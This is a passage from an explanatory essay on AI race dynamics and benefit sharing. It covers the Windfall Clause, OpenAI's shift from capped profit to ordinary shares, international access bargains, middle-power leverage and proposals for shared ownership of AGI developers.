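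Even then, the same facts can lead to either racing or restraint. Suppose that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development. Below an effective hazard of 0.5, where hazard is the rate at which disasters occur, the firms cannot sustain permanent restraint. Above 1, racing at full speed is no longer worthwhile against a rival that always races. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint can be stable.

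In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival races throughout gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing. The difference is tiny, but it is enough to make the firm race. If it expected its rival to slow down too, restraint would be better for both.

### When promises fail or the prize is control

The race model has a single winner. If several developers could succeed side by side, losing would be less bad, which has the same effect as lower enmity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is plausible that several could succeed, because a country might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals to dominate them.

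If several powerful systems exist, the losers' systems could also cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues find that this makes a race more dangerous, because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and because each team can rely on the others to provide safety. In one case, two teams have an enmity of 1 and do not know their capabilities. If the winner's precautions account for only 60 per cent of overall safety, each team takes 60 per cent of the precautions it would otherwise take.

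The model also assumes that a disaster harms everyone equally. Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and the runner-up would keep a quarter of the prize's value even in a disaster. The runner-up would have less to lose by reducing safety, so the leader could maintain only three quarters as much safety without being overtaken. A government that expected to survive in bunkers, or a company that expected the state to rescue it, might behave like this runner-up.

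The case for sharing the prize depends most on the assumption that the winner keeps its promise. In the worked case, a winner that broke a full pledge would get 1 instead of 0.6. If the teams believe the winner has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its pledge, they behave as if it had promised 90 per cent of the prize with certainty, and the risk of disaster is 28 per cent instead of zero. If they believe the chance is 50 per cent, the risk is 73 per cent. Bova and colleagues show that teams would rarely leave the agreement during the race, but they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

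They also assume that the prize is divisible, and that one part of it is as good as another. This is reasonable for money, but suppose half the value of winning is control over what advanced AI does, and the winner can give away only money. Giving away all the money is then a 50 per cent pledge, which lowers the risk only from 83 to 73 per cent. Even if control were only a tenth of the prize, giving away the rest would still leave a risk of 28 per cent.

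A government that expected a rival to subjugate it permanently could also consider the rival's control worse than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave this case, in which enmity is above 1, out of their model.

The winner might be able to hand control to a joint body instead. If each team considered this only 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, the formulas would again give zero risk and a payoff of 0.6 for both. But a winner that already controlled a superintelligent system could refuse. The teams would have to transfer control before anyone knew who would win, for example by building their systems to accept major orders only from the joint body. Each team would also need a way to check that its rivals had done the same.

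## The Windfall Clause, a promise to give away extreme profits

The pledge in the race model is based on a proposal under which companies would give away much less than the whole prize. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggested that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits in any year when those profits reach a large fraction of world output, such as 1 per cent. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to distribute wealth more fairly, and Bova and colleagues were surprised to find that such a promise could also make a race safer.

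A company gives up little by signing early, because it will probably never make enough profit to owe anything. If it does, it will be rich enough to resist paying. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019 and replaced it in 2025 with an ordinary shareholding, which gives its nonprofit more if the company is moderately successful but less if it is extremely successful.

### What a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues give an illustrative set of brackets that work like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. The dollar amounts below assume world output of $128 trillion, the 2026 figure at market exchange rates.

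| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In 2026 dollars | Share donated within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | Up to $128 billion | None |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1 per cent |
| 1 to 10 per cent | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20 per cent |
| Above 10 per cent | Above $12.8 trillion | 50 per cent |

Suppose a company earns $2 trillion before tax. It owes nothing on the first $128 billion, 1 per cent of the next $1,152 billion ($11.5 billion), and 20 per cent of the remaining $720 billion ($144 billion). The total is about $156 billion, or 7.8 per cent of its profit. Divided equally among 8.3 billion people, that comes to about $19 each.

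The contract would have to specify how to measure world output. At purchasing power parity, world output is about $223 trillion, so the same $2 trillion would be less than 1 per cent of it and the company would owe only about $18 billion.

The total payment rises smoothly, so a company always keeps more by earning more. The 1 per cent bracket is there mainly to get signatories used to paying while the sums are small, and to make it harder for them to argue later that they never meant to be bound. That rate is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity.

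Even the higher brackets would not fund the guaranteed income that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe unless one company dominated the world economy. A single signatory would need profits of about 16 per cent of world output to provide 5 per cent of world output.

### How far away the trigger is

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm in the world that earned enough to reach the 1 per cent bracket. The AI chipmaker NVIDIA has since reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, about twice as much as a year earlier. Even if it brought in that much every quarter for a year, and all $463 billion were profit, NVIDIA would owe only about $3.4 billion.

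It would need a profit of $1.28 trillion to reach the 20 per cent bracket. If its revenue kept doubling every year and half of that revenue were profit, it would get there in about two and a half years. Such growth would be very hard to sustain, but the trigger no longer looks as remote as it did in 2020. It also seems quite possible that a supplier will reach the trigger before any AI developer does, and a promise signed only by developers would then not cover the windfall.

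OpenAI is much further away. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that the company will use up $45 billion in cash this year and expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027. Even if all of that revenue were profit, OpenAI would still be in the zero bracket. Yet it is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian news report. That is about what a company would have to earn in a single year to reach the 20 per cent bracket.

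Profit is a poor measure of power, because a company that reinvests everything it earns could become dominant without owing anything under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments instead on market value, which managers cannot easily hold down without upsetting shareholders. But a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost of signing for a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it earned that much, it would owe $488 billion a year on their forecast of world output. When they reduce the value of each payment by 10 per cent for every year between 2019 and the payment date, the expected cost of the promise is $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

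In return, the company could expect goodwill from customers and find it easier to hire researchers who want to work for a responsible employer. Governments might also be less inclined to tax it heavily or nationalise it. These benefits would begin when the company signed, decades before it had to pay anything.

At least one company has made such an offer before, out of fear of nationalisation. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had earned.

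The low cost depends on the windfall being unlikely and far off. If the company had a 10 per cent chance of earning the same profits starting ten years after signing, the cost by the same method would be $170 billion. That is why O'Keefe and colleagues consider the project urgent.

The companies most willing to sign the Windfall Clause will tend to be those least likely to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, and argue that signing is evidence that a company does not expect a windfall soon. They suggest that companies with better prospects could promise a smaller share, which might bring in the companies that matter most but would reduce the payments.

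Signatories might also lose investors to rivals that had not signed. One solution is to donate shares instead of cash and let new investors buy preferred shares, which would have first claim on profits. Bova and colleagues avoid the problem in their model by binding nobody until everyone has joined. O'Keefe and colleagues say that if a clause would unavoidably create bad incentives, it may not be worth pursuing.

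### Whether company law allows it

Directors must act in the interests of their company, so shareholders might sue them for promising to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on the law of Delaware, where more major American companies are incorporated than in any other state. Its courts generally defer to directors' business judgement and allow charitable gifts of a reasonable size. The courts use the limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10 per cent of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable.

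A windfall payment could exceed that limit, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at $100 million. He later gained more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size, but the options were probably reasonable when Facebook granted them.

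Shareholders would normally have about three years after the signing to sue, and later payments would not restart that period. Even if they showed that the directors had breached their duties, a court would probably not block the payments, because doing so would harm recipients who had done nothing wrong.

The argument is persuasive for a company that signs early, but it would be much weaker for a board that promised a fifth of the profits it expected to earn next year. A court might also depart from precedent because the contract would be so unusual.

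Chinese company law requires companies to "bear social responsibilities", which seems to favour the Windfall Clause, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that the provision is unenforceable and that none of them is an expert on Chinese law.

### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible recipients:

- A fund run by experts would pay for the projects that improve human welfare most per dollar.
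- A trust would have every living person as an equal beneficiary.
- An "AI for Good" fund would pay teams to apply AI to goals that governments have already endorsed at the United Nations, such as ending hunger.

The trust best fits Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's criterion of universal benefit, and it would give everyone a reason to want the company to keep its promise. But $19 would make little difference to most people. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good than giving out the same amount in cash.

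An expert fund could choose such programmes, but its managers would control vast sums without having been elected. O'Keefe and colleagues would require several managers to approve each grant, recruit them from different countries, and forbid them to approve grants that mainly benefit their own countries. In the United States, usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore also want an independent party to be able to sue, a right the fund's charter could grant.

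### Enforcement against a company that has outgrown the courts

Some ways of evading the clause look manageable. The contract could count the profits of every subsidiary, so moving money between them would not reduce what the company owes. The company could not legally pay out the windfall as dividends first, because it has to set aside what it owes. Selling the AI system to a company that had not signed would not help either, since the sale price would count as profit.

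The clause would be much harder to enforce against a company more powerful than its enforcers. Such a company might use its AI to defeat any lawsuit, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with wide jurisdiction, making the company pay the recipients' legal fees, and giving the recipients part ownership of the company and access to any AI system that would help the company in court.

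This last measure is the most promising because it would share capability as well as money. But a company willing to break its promise could also refuse access, so the recipients would need access beforehand, perhaps through a copy that the company could not withdraw. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that no contract can guarantee that the rule of law will survive. The Windfall Clause also does not share control of advanced AI, since any stock the recipients received would carry no votes.

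### Spreading ownership and capability earlier

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that the clause takes effect only after one company has become extraordinarily rich. By then the company could use its wealth to overturn, avoid or ignore the promise. If it no longer needed many workers, it would also have less reason to compromise with them.

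Huang and Manning understate what a company would give. They write that a company whose profits equalled 10 per cent of world output would donate about 1.81 per cent of those profits, but the brackets require 1.81 per cent of world output, which is 18 per cent of the profits. The main objection still holds, because the company would keep 82 per cent of the money and all of its control over the technology.

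They also doubt that governments would let any company grow so large. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue equal to about 0.4 per cent of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and it was later broken up. This point is in tension with their first one, since if a government can break up a company, a court can probably hold that company to a contract. Such a company may also be hard to break up, because, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, American law forbids only anticompetitive conduct and not monopoly itself.

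Huang and Manning prefer "predistribution", which means spreading the ability to benefit from AI before the wealth concentrates. They suggest encouraging AI companies to list on the stock market so that more people can own shares. Governments could pool computing power internationally, support open-source AI and extend internet access. Developers could make new systems available in more languages and build tools that help workers do more instead of replacing them.

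O'Keefe and colleagues would probably reply with an argument from their discussion of a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies now. An obligation that starts sooner is more likely to fall due, so it costs companies more and they will resist it harder. This is a good reply to any plan that needs the companies' consent, but it is weaker against internet access or training, which governments can pay for themselves.

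Predistribution also has limits. If AI could do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, training and better tools would not help people earn a living. Pooled computing power and open-source models could also bring more competitors into a race, which in the race model makes disaster more likely. Wider ownership has neither problem, so it seems the strongest of these ideas. Huang and Manning see predistribution as a complement to later sharing and accept that both may be necessary.

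A small fee could also start now. In *The Intelligence Dividend*, Valenti observes that the Windfall Clause "has mostly sat on the shelf" and proposes combining the clause with a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity that large AI data centres use. At $5, a data centre drawing one gigawatt all year would pay about $44 million. That is tiny next to a windfall, but it would give a distribution system some money to distribute.

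### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI tried a promise of this kind before O'Keefe and colleagues published their report, which it helped to fund. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and needed billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit, in which investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in. For the first round the limit was 100 times, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

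The promise was looser than it sounded, because OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and warned in its announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* relays press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would reach 620-fold after ten years and exceed 3,800-fold after twenty.

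By 2025 the original cap may have been close to taking effect. A commenter on *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* reasoned that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its later valuation of $300 billion would have put the first investors at their limit. This estimate is rough because each sale of new shares reduces earlier investors' share of the company.

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares, which all rise in value together. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, although all but one of its own directors initially sat on the company's board too.

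Whether the public gained from the change depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the caps totalled C. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received nothing from the first C of returns and everything after that. It now receives 26 per cent of all returns. The new structure gives it more if total returns are below about 1.35C. If returns reached 10C, it would have received 90 per cent of them under the old structure, compared with 26 per cent now.

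The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This would narrow the gap if OpenAI is extremely successful, but OpenAI says only that the additional equity would be "significant".

The Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI is generous compared with the Windfall Clause. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets, a company would give away 26 per cent of its profits only if they exceeded about 13 per cent of world output. The Foundation also already holds its shares, so it would not have to enforce a promise against a company that had become too powerful to sue. But its percentage would normally shrink as OpenAI sells new shares.

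The attorneys general of California and Delaware had some influence over the change. It followed nearly a year of talks with them, and *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) says that OpenAI made several changes as a result. Bret Taylor chairs the OpenAI board, which approved the terms unanimously. But OpenAI did not need the consent of any outside recipient. A Windfall Clause would be a contract with such a recipient, which should make it harder to rewrite.

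### What the Foundation holds and gives

The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the Foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025, which lists $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The total of $167 billion is about $20 for every person in the world.

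The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025 per cent of its year-end assets, although it had begun the year with only about $14 million. Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for health research and making society more resilient to AI, but WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the commitment had no time frame.

In March 2026 the Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year, partly to soften the effects of AI on jobs and on children's mental health. By early December it had approved that amount and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report. A billion dollars is 0.6 per cent of the Foundation's assets.

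To give much more, the Foundation would probably have to sell shares, since OpenAI is still using up cash. It could do this without losing control of the company, because its power to appoint directors comes from special voting rights, not the size of its stake. But its board decides whether to give more. The beneficiaries of O'Keefe and colleagues' proposed trust could sue its managers, while members of the public have no comparable claim on the Foundation's $167 billion.

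## Sharing with countries that do not build frontier AI

Most countries have no frontier AI company to tax and depend on foreign suppliers for the best systems. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) examine what the leading countries, mainly the United States and China, could share with the rest of the world.

Sharing chips or copies of models can help a country become a new competitor in the AI race. Sharing money or supervised access is much less likely to do so, but the supplier can stop providing either. Countries that lost access to two leading American models in June 2026 now have a stronger reason to build their own.

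### What countries could share, and why

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of benefit sharing:

- **Resources for building AI** include computing power, technical skills, data and knowledge of training methods. Governments could pool chips, much as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise cloud computing.
- **Access to finished systems** can come through an app or through an interface that connects other software to a model on the developer's computers. A developer can also release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it.
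- **Money** could come from company profits, from taxes spent on foreign aid, or from a global fund that owns shares in AI companies.

Making AI available in a country does little for people who cannot afford it or get online. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. About a third of the world's population had no reliable internet connection. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

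Governments have several motives for sharing, and the motive affects what they share. A government that wants to reduce poverty might send cash, which people can spend on whatever they need most. One that wants other countries to be technologically independent would share chips and training. One that wants export markets would help foreigners buy its companies' products, as the American export bank did when it approved nearly $8 million in financing for AI purchases between 2020 and 2023. Sharing can also win diplomatic influence, or support for safety rules.

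Funding for this sharing has been small so far. An American partnership for developing countries pledged $100 million, not much more than the estimated $78 million of computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate sharing may prove unnecessary, because prices are falling and free models already reach most countries. This is plausible for chatbots but less so for profits, which don't tend to reach people who own no shares.

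### A moral claim to the benefits

Fairness could be a reason to share even with countries that have nothing to offer in return. In July 2026, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argued in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to honour such a claim.

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than a century, while women and babies elsewhere died in difficult births. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the modern seat belt, and the company let every other manufacturer use the design for free. The belt has saved roughly 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

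Gabriel and Kasirzadeh then give five arguments:

- People have human rights to essentials such as health and education, and technology is often the best available way to provide them.
- Someone who can do enormous good at little cost to themselves ought to do it.
- It is unfair that birthplace determines so much of a person's life. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country.
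- Inventors build on knowledge that people all over the world have accumulated and still help to maintain, so they owe something in return.
- The rules of the world economy are unjust to poor countries, and those who benefit from these rules should help to put that right.

Each argument has gaps. The first applies only until people's basic needs are met, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet necessary for meeting most of them. The second depends on what counts as a small cost, which is debatable for a technology that takes billions of dollars to develop. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on the arguments together and briefly add others, including that people exposed to AI's risks have a claim to its benefits. Inventors may deserve a larger share of those benefits than everyone else, but not the whole.

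The case against keeping everything is strong, but the evidence gives less guidance on how to share AI. The paper offers no new data on what AI does for poor countries, and its two historical examples, forceps and seat belts, are easy cases because they are cheap to copy and nobody could use them to overpower the inventor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that dangerous knowledge may have to stay restricted, in which case developers could provide services instead. They also separate the claim to material benefit from any right to a say in how AI is governed.

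### Access in exchange for restraint

A government that does not care about fairness might still share the benefits of AI to get something in return. Dennis and colleagues describe a bargain in which a country receives access or resources and, in exchange, follows safety standards or gives up dangerous AI development.

Suppose a country has a 5 per cent chance of catching up with the leaders. Success would be worth 100 units to it and the attempt would cost 3, so trying is worth 2 units on average. If the leaders offer a share worth 4 units on condition that it doesn't try, the country gains by accepting, as long as it thinks they are more than 50 per cent likely to keep their word. But if the share consists of chips that double the country's chance of catching up, trying becomes worth 7 units, which gives the country a reason to break the deal.

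*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a Frontier AI Collaborative could give countries that do not build frontier AI access to it. The Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies, similar to Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries. It would acquire or develop advanced systems, adapt them to neglected languages and needs, and offer them to countries that accept rules such as limits on military AI. The paper adds, more speculatively, that a neutral group with powerful AI of its own could calm a race between great powers, because falling behind would matter less.

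The Collaborative would have to spread useful systems without spreading dangerous ones, but the same system may be both. A model that can find and repair weaknesses in a power grid's software could also help someone attack the grid. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access alone would do much for development in countries that lack infrastructure and training.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes rewarding countries that regulate frontier AI with access to chips. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation is certified could import the most advanced chips. A registry would record each chip, and inspectors would carry out random audits. Belfield thinks this could be easier to enforce than nuclear controls, because many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, while each export-controlled nuclear-related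 good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The plan assumes that frontier AI will continue to need enormous numbers of chips. If better algorithms let developers build it with a small cluster, the agreement would control much less.

Most countries have little dangerous AI development to give up, so bargains with them would do little to slow the two leaders, the United States and China. But they can help enforce the rules, for example by refusing to host a company that wants to escape them. Their help could matter a great deal if the two leaders agreed on limits, but much less otherwise.

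### What the nuclear and biodiversity treaties delivered

The usual model for such a bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they were to get help with civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

Fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than many people had feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably only part of the reason, because American protection also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less need for their own weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Many members received the civil nuclear technology they were promised.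 The nuclear powers have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but none of the five that the treaty recognises has disarmed. Dennis and colleagues note that this lasting inequality has become increasingly contentious.

Nuclear history also shows the danger of sharing equipment. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear explosion, in 1974. The International Atomic Energy Agency now keeps a reserve of reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails, which gives them less reason to learn to enrich uranium themselves. Ho and colleagues cite this fuel bank as a precedent for their Collaborative. The AI equivalent would be to give countries access to a model's services without giving them the means to train one.

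Under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, countries rich in species agreed to make it easier for foreigners to use their plants, animals and microbes. Countries whose companies developed drugs or crops from this material agreed to share the profits and technology fairly. Much of the material that richer countries wanted was in poorer ones.

The convention has raised disappointingly little money. The United States, with its huge biotechnology industry, never ratified it. Companies could often use samples collected earlier, or download genetic sequences from public databases without asking the country of origin. Many species-rich countries introduced permits that made research harder. In 2024 the members agreed on a fund to which large companies that rely on genetic data should give 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue, but these payments are voluntary.

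In both treaties, the side with the technology made the vaguer promise. Inspectors could check whether a country was diverting uranium, but nobody could check whether a nuclear power was negotiating in good faith. An AI treaty would be more likely to deliver the promised benefits if it specified their amounts and dates and let an outside body verify both the benefits and the restraint. Countries that supply data for training AI should also ask for payment in advance, because they lose their leverage once a company has a copy of the data.

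### Which forms feed a race

Forms of sharing differ in how much they help a recipient train a competing model and in whether the supplier can take back what it shared.

| What is shared | Likely effect on a race | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Feeds it | Only future deliveries |
| Cloud computing | Feeds it, unless the provider blocks large training runs | Yes |
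| Training methods | Feeds it if the recipient also has chips | No |
| Technical skills | Feeds it slowly | No |
| Training data | Feeds it a little | No |
| Open weights | Feeds it | No |
| Supervised access | Mostly calms it | Yes |
| Tools for health care or farming | Little effect | Depends on the tool |
| Money | Mostly calms it | Only future payments |

Sharing chips carries the clearest risk, because a recipient can use them for almost any kind of AI. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, sharing technology that halves a narrow lead also halves the leader's chance of avoiding disaster. Renting out computing power is safer than handing over chips, because a cloud provider can check whether a customer is training a large model.

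Skills and training methods are less useful without chips, and skilled people can also leave the country. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022, so a training programme could end up supplying staff to the leading companies.

Open weights give the recipient lasting independence, but nobody can recall them if they prove dangerous. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model released in July 2026. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attacking a simulated company network, and it broke all the way through in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the strongest closed models.

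With supervised access, the developer keeps the weights and can block dangerous requests, but a rival can still compete by training its own model to imitate the answers. A country given money could also spend it on a rival AI programme, but it would still have to find someone willing to sell it chips. A promised share of the winner's profits can also make a race less intense, as in Bova, Müller and Harack's model, but it is difficult to get anyone to pay. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

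Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet infrastructure and tools for specific problems in health, education or farming. These carry little risk and don't need a treaty, but they would leave recipients with no influence over frontier AI.

### When a supplier withdraws access

The forms of sharing that are safest for countries leading in AI can be the least secure for other countries. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

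The order does not seem to have been aimed at those allies. According to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, the American government was worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. This should still worry allies, because it means they can lose access without provoking the United States.

A supplier could also cut off access deliberately. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country might come to depend on foreign AI for its public services and then face a threat to withdraw it. A frontier state could also restrict technology that would have spread through ordinary trade and then present lifting the restriction as a benefit, so that the recipient makes concessions for something it could otherwise have bought.

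Such fears can intensify the race that supervised access is supposed to ease. Leicht argues that if frontier AI is decisive and the United States is unreliable, a reasonable country would conclude that it needs its own frontier system, whatever that requires. Leicht still considers secure access deals the best hope, but thinks the evidence increasingly favours the pessimistic view.

Building a frontier AI system is unrealistic for most countries. Woodward and Rogoyski say that the cost of the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, so a project that takes three years to catch up would face costs 8 to 43 times higher than when it started. They recommend that these countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic computers, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool resources with neighbours.

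A guarantee of continued access protects a country only as far as the penalty for breaking it deters the supplier. A country would be better protected if it held a copy of the model that the supplier could not switch off, but the supplier could not stop the country from misusing that copy. Joint control might reduce both dangers, for example if the copy ran only in a data centre where each side could block certain uses but neither could shut the whole system down. Nobody has yet shown that this would work against a government determined to take over the data centre.

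### What middle powers could withhold

Some countries without frontier AI have much more influence than others. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can influence how companies deploy AI through its market, regulations or regional standing. Under several proposals made in 2026, these countries would bargain together.

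*Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, proposes a club of the European Union and countries such as Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, whose first priority would be guaranteed access to frontier models. *The Future's Not Set* recommends that allies pool their control over essential parts of the AI supply chain and trade it for access. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the main supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The United States needed the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to cooperate on its chip restrictions against China.

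Nash's bargaining solution shows how much such a threat could raise a coalition's share. Suppose a frontier country and a coalition of middle powers can share 100 units if they cooperate, but would get 80 and 4 without a deal. Under Nash's solution, they split the 16 units gained from cooperating equally, so the coalition ends up with 12. Now suppose the coalition could withhold chip-making equipment, which would leave the frontier country with 60 units and the coalition with 2 if they made no deal. The coalition's share under a deal would then rise to 21.

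The threat has to be credible, though, and each of the available ones has a weakness:

- **Chip-making equipment** is the strongest lever, but it works slowly because existing factories and data centres keep running. The United States could retaliate against allies that depend on it for defence, and a long embargo would encourage it to make the equipment itself.
- **Markets** matter to companies that need customers, but a country that shuts out the best AI also hurts its own businesses.
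- **Switching suppliers** is the threat in Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, which suggests that a bloc refused access could turn to open-weight models. But Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so this could replace one dependence with another.
- **Expertise and neutrality** are useful for testing models and verifying agreements, as Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* points out. Withholding them does little harm to a leader that doesn't want to be inspected.

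Middle powers are unlikely to gain much leverage through spending. Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 and says no coalition of middle powers could come close to that. A jointly owned AI project would therefore probably need at least one of the leading countries or companies as a partner.

How middle powers use their leverage matters as much as how much they have. Forethought advises liberal democracies to take advantage of the United States' need for their help in beating China to superintelligence, since America might otherwise end up producing 99 per cent of world output. This could win them a good share of the benefits, but it would also strengthen the United States in the race and alarm China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a different plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, under which middle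 powers would open their combined markets only to companies whose models pass safety tests and independent audits. If the rules applied equally to American and Chinese companies, neither country would gain a lead from them.

Such a coalition is beginning to form. According to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), Norway and Finland led a group of 20 countries and the EU that called for measures to control frontier models. The signatories include Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not Britain. So far they have not threatened to withhold anything.

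The poorest countries have little they could withhold as leverage, and they may gain nothing from a deal between the United States and its richer allies. A United Nations review of seven major international AI initiatives found that 118 countries had taken part in none of them. Middle powers could invite the poorest countries into a coalition, which would add customers and votes, but the middle powers would then have to share whatever they won. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to agree on a common safety agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

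## Two plans for shared ownership of the developer

A country that receives AI access or money from abroad depends on the supplier to keep providing it. Owning part of the developer would give the country a legal claim to the profits and perhaps a vote. Two proposals would spread ownership before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes leaving development to companies and letting people and states everywhere buy shares in them. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes giving the work to an international organisation in which the United States holds 52 per cent.

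Bostrom's model is much easier to adopt because most of it already exists, but it gives nothing to people who can't afford shares and very little control to those who buy them. MacAskill's plan gives every cooperating country a free stake and lets America's allies block some decisions. But it puts nearly all frontier development into one project, which the allies might not be able to restrain once it succeeds.

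### Companies open to the world's savings

Open global investment has five elements:

- People, funds and governments in many countries own shares in the developer.
- Legal and practical obstacles make it hard for any government to expropriate the company, meaning to seize it or its profits.
- The company has stronger internal oversight than an ordinary large firm, for example a board that meets more often.
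- The host government sets rules for responsible development, and may become a partner in the company.
- Countries add whatever international agreements they want and can reach.

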